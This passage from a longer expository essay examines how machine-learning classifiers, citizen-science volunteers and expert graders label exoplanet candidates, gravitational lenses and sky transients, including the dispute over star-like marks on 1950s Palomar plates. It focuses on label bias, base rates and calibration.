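Vespa's errors also affect machine learning, because validated planets serve as training examples. *Exoplanet Validation with Machine Learning* (Armstrong, Gamper and Damoulas, 2020) trained four classifiers on 2,274 Kepler signals labelled as confirmed planets and 6,059 labelled as false positives. Vespa had supplied the labels for about half of the known Kepler planets. Nobody had yet refuted Kepler-854b, 840b or 699b, so the classifiers learned from three stars labelled as planets unless another filter removed them.

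Three wrong labels in 2,274 do little harm, but a consistent bias in the labels is worse, because a classifier can learn it and a test on held-out examples will not reveal it. The main classifier used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that judges a new signal by its similarity to known ones. On held-out signals, it found 99.5% of those labelled as planets, and 98.4% of the signals it accepted had that label. These figures measure agreement with the labels, including any that vespa got wrong.

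Still, the classifiers did not simply reproduce vespa's answers. They used the shape of the dip and 38 measurements of each signal, including the star's size from Gaia and clues from individual pixels that vespa does not use. Armstrong and colleagues compared the Gaussian process classifier with vespa on the Kepler candidates, and the two agreed in 73% of cases when 50% was the dividing line. In 399 cases, vespa gave at most a 1% chance of a false positive while the classifier gave at most a 1% chance of a planet. The Kepler catalogue listed 375 of these as false positives. Of the 31 strong disagreements in the other direction, 24 were confirmed planets.

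The 375 cases mainly show what happens when someone uses vespa without the vetting it depends on. They are weaker evidence than the numbers suggest for Armstrong and colleagues' view that their classifier was more reliable. The disputed signals that Armstrong and colleagues examined closely had faults such as clear stellar eclipses or dimming centred on another star. Morton and colleagues had said that vespa's results hold only for signals that have already passed the tests for such faults. The classifier, however, had learned from the same catalogue's false-positive labels and from many of the measurements behind them.

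The classifiers could go wrong in a similar way. Nine signals that the Kepler team had never promoted to candidates scored above 99%. Each came from a pair of eclipsing stars. Kepler's software had found one of the two eclipses, removed it from the data, searched again and detected the other eclipse as a new signal. The software apparently tested the new signal for a second eclipse only after removing the first, so it found none. The signals had passed a test designed to catch them, and someone reading only the table of test results would have seen nothing wrong.

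The 99% threshold was also hard to verify. Armstrong and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 10,000 known planets to check that scores above 99% are right 99% of the time, more than four times as many as they had. For three of the classifiers, they filled the gap by interpolating between similar real examples. Interpolation smooths the statistics, but it cannot add a kind of planet or impostor that is missing from the labelled data.

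Armstrong and colleagues therefore set strict criteria. All four classifiers had to give a candidate more than a 99% probability of being a planet, its signal had to be strong, and its star could not be evolved or have a neighbour bright enough to cause the dip. Eighty-three new candidates passed. The team then ran vespa on them again with Gaia's distances and validated only the 50 that also passed vespa. This check is not fully independent, because so many of the planet labels came from vespa, but the new distances do address the kind of error behind Kepler-854b. The team also warned strongly against validating planets with any single method, including their own.

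Two methods can agree and both be wrong if they lack the same information. Brown dwarfs have masses between those of planets and stars, and many are about as wide as Jupiter. Santerne and colleagues had spent years measuring the wobbles of stars with giant-planet candidates from Kepler. Of the 111 candidates they could identify, 66 were not planets, including three brown dwarfs. Vespa gave at least two of the three a false-positive probability below 1%. The Gaussian process classifier gave the three an average planet probability of 91%, compared with 71% for the real planets in the sample. Its 99% threshold would have excluded the brown dwarfs, but only because its probabilities were conservative for all large objects. A light curve contains very little information about mass, so a third method using the same light curves would probably have the same problem.

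### Training on simulated impostors

In 2022 Valizadegan and colleagues used a deep neural network called ExoMiner to validate 301 more Kepler candidates. A later version also works on data from TESS, the NASA satellite that has been searching most of the sky for planets since 2018. The TESS version vets and ranks candidates but does not validate them, according to *RAVEN* (Hadjigeorghiou, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025).

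Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues wanted a validation program for TESS that did not depend on other people's labels. They simulated planets and eclipsing stars around real, well-measured stars and added the resulting dips to those stars' TESS light curves. They then searched the altered light curves and trained their program, RAVEN, on the signals the search recovered, which included 44,907 of the 115,511 simulated planets. The labels were correct because the team knew what it had simulated.

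The simulations covered eight types of false positive. The team dropped one of them, a planet crossing an unrelated background star, because only 405 of 865,110 simulated systems produced a detectable dip. RAVEN therefore compares each candidate with the seven remaining simulated types, and also with an eighth group of real TESS signals, mostly from variable stars and noise. For each comparison, two different classifiers score the candidate and the program averages their scores.

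The program then adjusts the scores for how common each explanation is. The prior combines how often such a system occurs, how often it produces a detectable dip and how often the search recovers the dip. For planets and for eclipsing pairs at the target star, the team's figures give:

planet: 0.302 × 0.0249 × 0.389 ≈ 0.0029

eclipsing pair: 0.039 × 0.1978 × 0.956 ≈ 0.0074

The search should therefore find about 2.5 eclipsing pairs for every planet. To reach a final probability of 99%, a candidate needs a classifier score of 99.6%, or odds of about 250 to 1.

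RAVEN and vespa apply their 99% thresholds differently. Vespa adds up the probabilities of all the alternative explanations and requires the total to be below 1%. RAVEN compares the planet with each simulated alternative separately, requires odds of 99 to 1 in the planet's favor each time, and does not calculate an overall probability. With seven alternatives, each could be 1/99 as likely as the planet, and the probability of a planet would then be 99/106, or 93%. Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues describe their rule as conservative. If one alternative is much more likely than the others, as will often be the case, the two rules give nearly the same answer. Readers who want to use RAVEN's figure as a probability should look at all seven comparisons.

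The team tested RAVEN on 1,361 TESS candidates that other astronomers had already classified: 705 planets, 630 false positives of astronomical origin and 26 false alarms. RAVEN classified 87.1% of them correctly at a 50% threshold. The figure rose to 91% when the team left out candidates more than 16 times as wide as Earth, a size range the simulated planets did not cover.

Accuracy at a 50% threshold is a poor guide to validation, which uses a threshold of 99%. At 99%, RAVEN accepted 210 of the 705 planets and five of the false positives, so 2.3% of the objects it accepted were not planets, over twice what the threshold should allow. All five were eclipsing stars that appeared to be 12 to 15 times Earth's size, the range in which planets, brown dwarfs and small stars look alike. RAVEN therefore validates only candidates less than eight times as wide as Earth, a limit that Shporer and colleagues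 had recommended.

No known false positive in the test passed both the probability threshold and the size limit. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to verify the 99% standard. Even if all 210 accepted planets had been below the size limit, finding no errors among them would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.4%.

The test sample also contained an unusually high share of planets, about 52% of the 1,361 candidates, because earlier vetting had removed most of the obvious false positives. At a looser threshold of 90%, RAVEN accepted 420 planets and 12 false positives, so 97% of the candidates it accepted were planets. If only 5% of the candidates had been planets and RAVEN had made errors at the same rates, that figure would have been about 63%. The real drop is probably smaller, since many of the false positives in a raw search are easier to recognise.

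One case in the sample suggests that simulating each impostor separately is worthwhile. K2-399b was a validated planet until 2024, when Lillo-Box and colleagues found that it was an eclipsing pair in a triple system. Of all RAVEN's comparisons, K2-399b scored worst against that arrangement. Such a result can help astronomers choose the next observation, while a single overall probability would not.

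Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN*, ran RAVEN on 2.26 million stars. They validated 118 new planets, including 31 that they were the first to detect. If each has a 99% chance of being real, about one is false. If all were at the 93% limit, about eight would be. The team also published more than 2,000 candidates that are probably planets but did not meet the standard for validation.

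The T16 search of 2026 put far less weight on validation. Its team published about 10,000 candidates and confirmed one planet, so the two searches should not be compared by their number of discoveries. Publishing so many untested signals as candidates does little harm as long as users of the list remember that the signals are untested.

### How the archive records a refuted planet

Most researchers who need a list of known planets get it from the NASA Exoplanet Archive. Before July 2022, the archive removed a planet and its data once someone published a refutation. It now labels such an object "False Positive Planet" and takes it out of the main planet tables, but keeps its data on the page for that star system. Staff are also restoring data removed under the old practice. This helps anyone who builds or tests a classifier, because planets that once passed validation are among the hardest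 false positives available.

A withdrawn planet can also be reinstated. The archive lists reinstated targets, and some of the planets on the list were confirmed, refuted and then confirmed again.

Two planets, Kepler-468b and Kepler-1415b, remain confirmed even though the Kepler False Positive Working Group judged them false positives. The group published its verdict in a supplement to the mission's final catalogue, which the archive does not count as a peer-reviewed refutation. Requiring such a refutation is sensible because it prevents a planet from being removed on the basis of a judgement that outsiders cannot examine. But a refutation takes time to write and brings little credit, so an error about an obscure planet may stand for years.

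Errors of this kind can get into training sets. Armstrong and colleagues removed a small number of objects that one column of the Kepler table listed as confirmed and another as false positives. The Gaussian process classifier gave two of the remaining "confirmed" planets, KOI-2708.01 and KOI-697.01, planet probabilities below 1%. The team then found that KOI-2708.01 was already a certified false positive, because its period matched that of another object, and that the signal of KOI-697.01 almost certainly came from a background star. The classifier was right about both objects despite their incorrect training labels, but a person had to check the individual records to establish this.

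## Gravitational lenses sorted by networks, volunteers and experts

Astronomers have only an image of most gravitational-lens candidates, whereas planet hunters can run more tests on a light curve. A lens candidate enters the catalogue when enough people who inspect its image think it shows a lens. The largest search of this kind used the first main data release (DR1) of the Euclid space telescope. Its team published the results in November 2026, with estimates of how many lenses each stage of the search missed.

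### What a lens looks like, and what imitates it

In a typical lens, a massive reddish galaxy lies in front of a bluer, star-forming one. We see the bluer galaxy as arcs on either side of the red one or, if the two line up almost perfectly, as a complete ring. Strong lensing always produces more than one image, so an inspector who finds an arc on one side looks for a smaller "counter-image" on the other. Without one, the arc may be a background galaxy whose shape the nearer galaxy only slightly distorts, or it may have nothing to do with lensing. Counter-images are easy to miss because they are often faint and close to the bright centre of the nearer galaxy. The whole pattern is also tiny, with a typical ring radius in the new catalogue of 0.85 arcseconds, or eight to nine pixels of Euclid's sharpest camera.

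Inspectors have to watch for spiral arms, the long tails of stars that merging galaxies pull out, rings of young stars around a galaxy's centre, and unrelated galaxies that happen to lie side by side.

About 20 objects puzzled even the people running the search. They were rings with nothing visible in the middle, so if they were lenses, something dark would have to be bending the light. Lines, Holloway and colleagues (2026), who present the catalogue in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A*, think a collision is more likely. When one galaxy passes through the disc of another, it can set off a wave that leaves a ring of new stars and an almost empty centre. Every ring has a neighbour that could have done this. In the one case where spectra exist for both, the ring and its neighbour have redshifts of 0.7718 and 0.7732, which puts them at practically the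 same distance, whereas a lensed ring would lie far behind.

### Why networks trained on simulations make mistakes

An earlier Euclid search, whose results came out in March 2025, covered a small early release called Q1. Training a network from scratch takes tens of thousands of examples, but astronomers then knew of only about 200 real lenses in Euclid images, so the five teams that built networks relied mainly on simulated lenses. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* (Lines, Collett and colleagues, 2025) reports what experts found when they graded the 1,000 highest-scoring objects from each network.

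| Network | Lowest score in its top 1,000 | Grade A or B | Grade C | Not a lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 103 | 46 | 851 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 36 | 22 | 942 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 13 | 1 | 986 |
| 4 (Zoobot) | 0.999 | 163 | 67 | 770 |
| 5 | 0.967 | 7 | 10 | 983 |

Network 3 gave all of its top 1,000 a score of at least 0.983, and 13 of them were probable or definite lenses.

Some of these mistakes probably came from the simulations. A network can learn quirks of simulated lenses, such as the direction in which the telescope's optics smear the light. Two of the three sets of simulations also used unusually bright, massive galaxies, which produce large rings that are easier to spot than most real ones.

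Simulations can't be the whole explanation, because Zoobot did best with only simulated lens examples, whereas three of the four weaker networks had also trained on real lenses. Zoobot's advantage probably came from its earlier training on 92 million classifications of galaxy shapes by volunteers, which taught it what spirals and mergers look like. Most of its remaining mistakes were chance alignments. Its developers also got better results with a small set of non-lenses rich in spirals and rings than with random galaxies. Good examples of lookalikes may matter as much as good examples of the target, but the five networks differ in too many other ways to prove this from the table.

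For DR1 the teams retrained their networks on real lenses from Q1 and on another 1,245 from a quick search of 200 square degrees of the new data. Fogliardi, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing deep-learning models*, also trained one of the five networks on 13,000 objects that older networks had wrongly flagged as lenses. Volunteers had rejected 8,800 of these, and experts had rejected the other 4,200 after volunteers passed them.

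Experts found no non-lenses in the top 1,000 objects from two of the best new networks, but those objects were the best of 68 million, compared with 1.1 million in 2025. Fogliardi's figures allow a fairer comparison, and they show that their network finds a much larger share of the lenses than Zoobot did, at the same reliability. Of the roughly 70,000 objects it ranked highest, 11,256 (16%) were grade A or B, the same share as in Zoobot's top 1,000. Those 11,256 make up about 75% of all the A and B lenses in the new catalogue, while Zoobot's 163 were only 33% of those in the old one.

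Training first on simulated lenses still helped. When Fogliardi and colleagues skipped this step, the network's reliability at high completeness fell by 84% in one version and 75% in another.

### From 68 million objects to 26,662

DR1 covers 2,000 square degrees and contains about 900 million sources. The team kept those that were bright enough and neither pointlike nor saturated, which left 68 million. All five networks scored each one.

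The networks' raw scores were not comparable, so the team first ran a trial on 50 square degrees. Volunteers and experts inspected the top-ranked objects from each network, which showed how the share of real lenses fell further down each list. Holloway and colleagues then used that share to set the thresholds for the rest of the survey. An object went to volunteers if any network, or a combination of the best two, ranked it above the point where 8% of objects were grade A or B.

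The 6,975 volunteers worked on Space Warps, a public website for finding lenses. In the first round they marked each picture as a lens or not, and each picture got 6 to 25 votes. Promising objects went on to a second round, where ten volunteers graded each one from A to X. The best of these went to 67 experts. On average, ten experts graded each object, using the same scale as in the search for edge-on lenses.

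Objects with very high scores from the networks, or from the first round of volunteers, went straight to the experts. Skipping stages matters because losses compound from one stage to the next. If three stages in a row each keep 80% of the lenses, only 51% survive all three.

The team set the networks' shortcut at the point where the trial suggested that at least 80% of objects would be grade A or B. About 8,500 objects went through it in the main search, and 6,300 of them (74%) got those grades. This was slightly below the prediction, but the gap was much smaller than the one between earlier networks' test-set figures and their performance on the sky.

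The experts graded 26,662 objects: 6,073 as A, 8,999 as B, 9,010 as C and 2,580 (about 10%) as X, meaning not a lens. The low rejection rate reflects well on the earlier stages, but it also shows how strict the thresholds had to be. The experts had time to grade only 0.04% of the 68 million objects, and many real lenses never reached them.

### How a volunteer's vote changes the score

Volunteers differ in skill, so Space Warps tests them as they work. In the 2025 search, described by Walmsley, Holloway and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A*, about one picture in ten had a known answer. These test pictures came from a pool of 4,386 simulated lenses and 7,320 non-lenses. Volunteers learned at once whether they were right, and the software updated its estimate of their skill:

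chance of recognising a lens = (1 + lenses marked correctly) / (2 + lenses shown)

The same formula, with non-lenses in place of lenses, gives the chance of recognising a non-lens. Both chances start at 1/2 for a newcomer, so a newcomer's votes have no effect.

Suppose a volunteer has marked seven of eight simulated lenses correctly, and all eight non-lenses. The first chance is 8/10, or 80%. The second is 9/10, so the volunteer calls a non-lens a lens 10% of the time. A "lens" vote from this person is eight times as likely for a lens as for a non-lens, and by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by eight:

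odds after the vote = odds before the vote × 0.80 / 0.10

A "not a lens" vote multiplies them by 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22.

Every object starts with a probability of 0.0005, or odds of 1 to 1,999. One "lens" vote from such a volunteer raises the probability to 0.4%, two to 3%, three to 20% and four to 67%. Five votes raise the odds to 8⁵/1,999, or about 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

The multiplication is valid only if the volunteers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that one non-lens in a thousand is a very good lookalike, such as a spiral with a single bright arm, and that 80% of volunteers take it for a lens. They still mark 10% of the other non-lenses as lenses. Out of a million objects, the expected numbers with five "lens" votes out of five are:

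- real lenses: 500 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 164
- lookalikes: 1,000 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 328
- other non-lenses: 998,500 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 10

Only 164 of these 502 objects are lenses, so the true probability is 33% instead of 94%. More votes would hardly help, because volunteers vote for the lookalikes as often as for the lenses. The test pictures would probably not reveal the problem, because the lookalikes raise a volunteer's overall error rate on non-lenses only from 10% to 10.07%.

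The real scores are overconfident in this way. In DR1, an object could go straight from the first round to the experts if its score put the chance that it was not a lens below one in 700 million. Reaching that threshold would take 14 "lens" votes in a row from the volunteer above. About 2,500 objects reached that threshold in the main search, and the experts graded roughly 1,600 of them (64%) as A or B.

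Besides shared errors, another cause is that Space Warps asked volunteers to mark doubtful cases as lenses, so experts may give a C to something that a volunteer reasonably called a lens. Holloway and colleagues treat the numbers as scores rather than probabilities because the test lenses were simulated. The scores still rank objects usefully, but the team could find out how likely an object with a given score was to be a lens only by having experts grade some of the objects with that score.

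### What the random pictures revealed

The networks rejected about 60 million objects in the main search. To estimate how many lenses were among them, the team picked 50,000 of the 68 million objects at random and showed them to volunteers, whether or not the networks had rejected them. After the usual vetting, these yielded 5 grade A lenses, 16 grade B and 34 grade C. The networks had passed all five grade A lenses but rejected one of the grade B lenses.

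The one missed lens found in the random sample of 50,000 rejected pictures represents an estimated 5,000 missed lenses in the survey. Each picture in the sample stands for about 1,200 rejected objects, and the volunteers passed to the experts only about 24% of the A and B lenses that the networks had not already sent them, so the estimate is 1,200/0.24. It is very uncertain because it rests on one picture. Even the count of zero for grade A is compatible with up to about 5,800 missed lenses, more than the search found in the same area.

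To estimate how many lenses the volunteers had missed, the team showed experts two smaller random samples, about 1,000 objects from the first round and 2,000 from the second, regardless of how the volunteers had classified them. The table gives the resulting estimates for the main search, which excludes the 250 square degrees used for training and the trial.

| Stage | Grade A found | Grade A lost | A and B found | A and B lost |
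|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 4,000 | 490 (0–5,800) | 6,300 | 5,300 (400–21,700) |
| Volunteers, first round | 470 | 270 (30–1,800) | 1,600 | 7,100 (3,900–11,700) |
| Volunteers, second round | 510 | 860 (630–1,200) | 2,700 | 7,000 (6,400–7,800) |

The columns add up to 4,980 grade A lenses found and 1,620 lost, a completeness of 75%. For grades A and B together, the totals are 10,600 found and 19,400 lost, or 35%. The published figures are slightly lower, at 73% and 34%, because the team used the full range of possible losses and corrected for duplicate pictures. For the whole release, including the areas searched earlier, Lines and colleagues give 81% and 43%.

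The search missed an estimated 19,400 lenses of grade A or B, mainly because the experts had limited time. They spent time on only 2,580 non-lenses, and even a perfect sorting system would have produced more lenses than they could grade.

Random pictures also protect against a feedback loop in training. Each generation of networks learns from lenses that the previous one helped to find, so later networks could keep missing the kinds of lens that the first ones missed. In 2025 the team included 40,000 random pictures, which contained 31 lenses of grade A or B, and the networks had picked out only 21 of these. The random sample implies about 775 lenses per million galaxies, while counting only the lenses the search found gives about 457.

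In DR1 the networks passed 20 of the 21 A and B lenses in the random sample, although they selected a much smaller share of all objects. Some of this improvement may not be real, because lenses that the networks missed were less likely to be counted. Objects the networks scored highly could go straight to the experts, but those they rejected could reach the experts only if volunteers voted for them.

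All these figures take the experts' grades as the truth, so a lens that the experts would have failed to recognise does not count as missed. An injection test can detect such cases, and the team ran one by mixing simulated lenses into the pictures that people saw. Usually fewer than 20% of the simulated lenses with faint arcs, meaning a signal-to-noise ratio below about 10, got through all the human stages. The team did not test the networks this way, because networks score simulated lenses differently from real ones. The Kepler team, by contrast, could send its planted transits through the entire process.

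### How far the experts agree

The team combines the grades by counting an A as 3 points, a B as 2, a C as 1 and an X as 0, then averaging them. The boundaries between the final grades are a matter of choice, and the one between A and B has changed. An A took an average above 2 in the 2025 catalogue, but takes 2.5 in the DR1 catalogue. An object with four votes for A and six for B averages 2.4, so it would get an A in the first catalogue and a B in the second. Comparisons between the two catalogues should use the combined number of A and B lenses, because the boundary between B and C stayed at 1.5.

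Holloway and colleagues compared how 19 experts graded the 50 pictures with the most grades. Some experts gave high grades far more readily than others. The paper suggests several reasons, including differences in experience, tiredness after many pictures, and the vague line between a "probable" and a "possible" lens.

The team corrected for this by comparing each expert's grades with the average of everyone else's. If someone often gives an A where the others give a B, their A counts as weaker evidence for an A. The correction removes individual optimism but can't remove a mistake that most experts share, because it only compares experts with each other.

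Sharper images provide a better check. Rojas and colleagues are using Euclid images to re-grade lens candidates from earlier surveys, many of which were found in much blurrier images from ground-based telescopes. Some have turned out to be obvious non-lenses. According to Lines and colleagues, 549 of those that still look like lenses lie in the area of the DR1 search, with 303 graded as sure and 246 as only possible. The DR1 search found 96% of the sure ones and 56% of the possible ones. Even the 96% probably overstates the share of all lenses that the search would find, because ground-based surveys mostly find bright lenses with large rings.

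Another check is to fit a physical model. Software tests whether a plausible arrangement of mass could bend a background galaxy's light into the observed shape. It also subtracts the nearer galaxy's light, which can reveal a hidden counter-image or show that there isn't one. In 2025 the fit worked for 374 of 488 high-grade candidates. After looking at the models, the team decided that 59 of the 374 (16%), including seven graded A, were not lenses. In 60 other cases the model revealed a counter-image that nobody had been able to see.

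The same check on DR1 cast doubt on far fewer candidates, about 0.4% of grade A and 4.8% of grade B. The candidates may well be better, but the test had also changed. A candidate counted as doubtful only if at least half of the people reviewing its model chose "unsure if lens". Reviewers agreed that the model was successful for 67% of grade A candidates and 43% of grade B. They reached no consensus on any verdict for 17% of grade A and 38% of grade B, so a candidate that wasn't counted as doubtful was not necessarily confirmed as a lens.

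### Comparing the grades with spectra

Spectra add information that no picture contains, because they show whether an arc has a higher redshift than the galaxy in front of it, as a lensed arc must.

So far very few DR1 candidates have useful spectra. DESI, a large survey, has measured both redshifts for 20 of them: 12 of grade A, 5 of grade B and 3 of grade C. One of the grade C objects is a tilted disc galaxy with a blue ring near its centre, which could easily have been a spiral arm. The spectrum showed light from a galaxy far behind the disc, so it is almost certainly a lens that the experts had underrated. Another grade C object remains uncertain despite its two redshifts. It has no obvious counter-image, so the background galaxy may be only slightly distorted.

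Astronomers also took new spectra of 12 candidates with a telescope at Palomar Observatory in California. For one grade A candidate, the light from the position of the arc had the same redshift as the galaxy in front. This is evidence against a lens, but it is inconclusive because the atmosphere may have blurred some of the galaxy's light into the measurement. One doubtful case in 12 is compatible with an error rate anywhere from less than 1% to almost 40%.

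Two older projects show how much such rates depend on the choice of targets. In the AGEL survey, Tran and colleagues (2022) took spectra of candidates that a neural network had found in ground-based images and that people had then inspected. They counted 68 of 77 candidates as lenses, a success rate of 88%. They had redshifts for both galaxies in 53 of the 68, and for only one galaxy in the other 15. If success requires both redshifts, the rate is 69%.

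Zhong, Li and Napolitano (2022) worked in the opposite order, using networks called GaSNets to search 1.3 million galaxy spectra for signs of a second, more distant galaxy, and then looking for arcs in ground-based images. A preliminary check confirmed about 38% of the candidates.

The AGEL and GaSNets candidates were selected differently, so their success rates don't show that searching pictures works more than twice as well as searching spectra. The AGEL targets already looked like lenses and were bright enough for a good spectrum. The GaSNets candidates had spectra that suggested a galaxy in the background, but that galaxy might not be close enough to the line of sight to produce several images. Some may also be real lenses with rings too small to see from the ground, in which case the 38% depends as much on the sharpness of the images as on the candidates.

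The choice of targets could have a similar effect on DR1. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of grade A candidates are lenses, 70% of grade B and 30% of grade C. A team that took spectra only of grade A candidates would report a success rate of 95%, while one that picked at random from all three grades in the same catalogue would report 61%.

A survey called 4SLSLS, due to start in late 2026, plans to measure both redshifts for 10,000 lenses. That would be enough to replace the grades with measured probabilities, provided that the targets include a random selection from each grade. If astronomers choose mainly the brightest and clearest candidates, they will learn little about the faint ones, on which the experts disagree most.

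## Transients and the labels a classifier learns from

Astronomers can use a spectrum to correct an expert's grade for a lens years later, because the lens will still be there. They have much less time to check a transient, something that appears or brightens in the sky and then fades, such as an exploding star. Modern surveys therefore return to the same patch of sky within days. Astronomers can no longer do this for thousands of star-like marks on photographic plates from the 1950s, and they still disagree about whether any of the marks were lights in the sky.

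### How live surveys separate real from bogus

The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF) photographs the northern sky every few nights from Palomar Observatory in California. The new Rubin Observatory in Chile does the same for the southern sky. Software subtracts an older reference image from each new one to reveal what has changed. *Machine Learning for Observational Cosmology* (2023) explains that the atmosphere and small errors in the telescope's pointing also make two images of the same field differ, and that real events are a tiny fraction of the spots left after subtraction.

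The survey sends an alert for each promising spot, usually with small cutouts from the new image, the reference image and the difference image, as *Pre-training Vision Models for the Classification of Alerts from Wide-field Time-domain Surveys* describes. A "real/bogus" classifier scores the detections so that astronomers can ignore most of them. Rubin's classifier gives each detection a reliability score, which Acero-Cuellar, Bianco and Bellm (2026) evaluate in *Performance of Machine-Learned Reliability Scoring for Image Differencing*.

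Wright, Smartt and colleagues (2015), in *Machine learning for transient discovery in Pan-STARRS1 difference imaging*, trained three kinds of classifier on about 32,000 real and bogus detections from a survey in Hawaii, holding back a quarter of them for testing. When the best classifier let through 1% of the bogus detections, it appeared to miss about 10% of the real ones. But some of the labels were doubtful, and some of the misses were variable stars or flickering galaxy centres. After allowing for these, the team estimated that the classifier missed about 6%.

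Newer classifiers make fewer errors. In 2021, Killestein and colleagues reported rates below 1% for both kinds of error with a classifier for the GOTO survey. They avoided human labels by using known asteroids as the real examples, since astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will be on any night.

As in lens searches, real events are so rare that even a 1% false-positive rate lets through many false candidates. The next image removes many of these, because a cosmic ray is unlikely to hit the same spot twice, whereas a supernova will still be there a few nights later. Repetition is an imperfect test, since a badly subtracted bright star can leave a spot every night and an asteroid will have moved on. For the most interesting candidates, astronomers take a spectrum, which can show whether the light comes from a supernova, a flaring star in our own galaxy or something else.

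These later observations also provide better labels for training. In a later paper, Wright and colleagues note that experts usually have to inspect detections one by one to keep wrong labels out of the training set, and that finding enough examples is hardest for rare kinds of transient. A supernova mislabeled as bogus may reappear in the next image, but a flash lasting less than a second will not, and a survey today would probably attribute it to a satellite.

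### Star-like marks on plates from the 1950s

ZTF uses the same telescope used for the first Palomar Observatory Sky Survey between 1949 and 1958. The survey photographed each field on a red-sensitive glass plate for about 50 minutes. It also took a blue plate, about half an hour apart from the red one.

A project called VASCO, led by Beatriz Villarroel, compared scans of these plates with modern catalogues to look for stars that had vanished. It found none, but it did find thousands of star-like points that appear on one red plate and nowhere else, including nine close together on a plate from 12 April 1950.

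If the points are lights in the sky, they were probably very brief, because anything that moved and shone throughout the exposure would have left a streak. The VASCO team thinks many were sunlight glinting off flat, tumbling objects in orbit. The first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, was not launched until October 1957, so this would mean that unknown objects were circling Earth before then. The points could instead be flaws in the plates.

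### When "spurious" means "not in a modern catalogue"

Hambly and Blair (2024), in *On the nature of apparent transient sources*, examined the nine points with a random forest, a classifier that combines the results of many decision trees. It used six measurements of each point, and the most important was how the point's brightness falls off from its centre. The training examples came from the same plate as the nine points. They labelled an example a star if it matched a star in the Gaia satellite's catalogue, a galaxy if it matched a galaxy in the Pan-STARRS catalogue, and spurious if it had no match in either within 5 arcseconds. The classifier put all nine points in the spurious class, with probabilities between 62% and 99%.

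A genuine flash in 1950 would also have no match in a modern catalogue, so any other flashes on the plate were labelled "spurious" in the training data. Villarroel, Solano and Marcy (2025) point this out in *On the Image Profiles of Transients in the Palomar Sky Survey* and note that VASCO selects its transients by practically the same rule. The classifier's result therefore means that the nine look more like other unmatched points than like stars, but it cannot show what the unmatched points are.

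Hambly and Blair also had evidence that did not depend on these labels. The nine were sharper and rounder than most stars of the same brightness. A neighbouring plate had more than 100 similar points in the area where the two plates overlap, and none appeared on the first plate. A common flaw explains so many unmatched points more easily than unknown satellites do, although some could still be flashes.

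Hambly and Blair also suggested a cause. The public scans came from copies of the original plates. To make the copies, technicians first made a glass positive, in which stars are light on a dark background, and then made negatives from it. A tiny hole in the positive's emulsion would look like a star on every negative. Hambly and Blair recommended inspecting the original plates.

Villarroel and colleagues replied that a flash should look sharper than a star. During a long exposure, the atmosphere, the wind and small tracking errors smear a star's image by one to three arcseconds, whereas a flash of less than a second is over before its image can move. This prediction is reasonable, but one would also expect some flaws to look like sharp, round points, so sharpness does little to distinguish flashes from flaws.

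### What 250 labels can show

In April 2026, Bruehl, Doherty and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different classifier (*Machine Learning Supports Existence of Previously Unrecognized Transient Astronomical Phenomena*). They trained it on 250 candidates. Villarroel, a co-author, had inspected the red and blue images of each and labelled 134 as likely real and 116 as defects. Bruehl, whom Villarroel had trained, rechecked some of them, and the two settled any disagreements by discussion.

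In testing, the classifier accepted 71% of the candidates labelled real and rejected 71% of those labelled defects. The team then scored VASCO's catalogue of 107,875 candidates and concluded that a real population of transients exists.

Bruehl and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for the labels. They compare the problem to psychiatry, where researchers have tested diagnostic criteria against the opinions of experienced clinicians. But those researchers wanted to know which patients had a disorder, while the dispute over the plates is about whether *any* of the candidates are real.

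Bruehl and colleagues also argue that the classifier could not have worked so well if every candidate were a defect. Given a randomly chosen "real" example and a randomly chosen "defect" example, the classifier gives the "real" one the higher score 81% of the time. If all 250 were defects, they reason, the labels would be random and this figure would be about 50%.

That would be true only if the labels had nothing to do with what the marks look like. Suppose all 250 were flaws, and Villarroel labelled the neat, round ones real and the ragged ones defects. A classifier could still learn to tell the two groups apart very well. The 81% shows that the labels follow visible differences, but not that they are right.

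This is a practical problem because the team picked clearly identifiable defects, such as dust, hairs, scratches and obvious emulsion faults, while the flaws in dispute look like stars. If the classifier accepts 71% of real flashes and also 71% of star-like flaws, a positive result does not change the odds that a candidate is a flash rather than a flaw.

Even if every label is correct, a positive result means little without a base rate. The reliability formula used earlier for lenses gives these results, with a completeness of 71% and a false-positive rate of 29%:

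| Share of candidates that are real | Share of positive results that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 55% |
| 1 in 10 | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.4% |
| None | 0% |

The first row uses VASCO's own estimate that about a third of the catalogue's entries are solar reflections (Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues, 2026, *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*). Someone who thinks objects in orbit before Sputnik are very unlikely would start from a much lower figure, and the classifier would barely change their mind.

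The number of positive results provides a rough check on the estimate of one third. If a fraction b of the candidates is real, the classifier should flag this share of the catalogue:

share flagged = 0.71b + 0.29(1 − b)

If b, the share of candidates that are real, were one third, 43% of the candidates should test positive. Villarroel and colleagues report that only 32.4% scored 0.5 or more. If the 71% figures apply at that score, b is about 8%, and only about 18% of the positive results are real. This estimate is very uncertain because the false-positive rate comes from just 116 defects. That small sample alone means b could be anywhere from zero to about 22%. The estimate also assumes that the 116 defects resemble those in the full catalogue, which they may not.

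Bruehl and colleagues tried to calibrate the scores so that 0.8 would mean an 80% chance of the "real" label, but the calibration failed and they used the raw scores. These are not probabilities, yet the team describes the top tenth of the catalogue as having a probability of about 0.8 or more of being real.

### Earth's shadow and nuclear tests

In addition to using the labels, Bruehl and colleagues looked for two patterns that the VASCO team had reported earlier and that, in their view, plate flaws could not produce. If the highest-scoring candidates showed these patterns most strongly, that would suggest the classifier had picked out something real.

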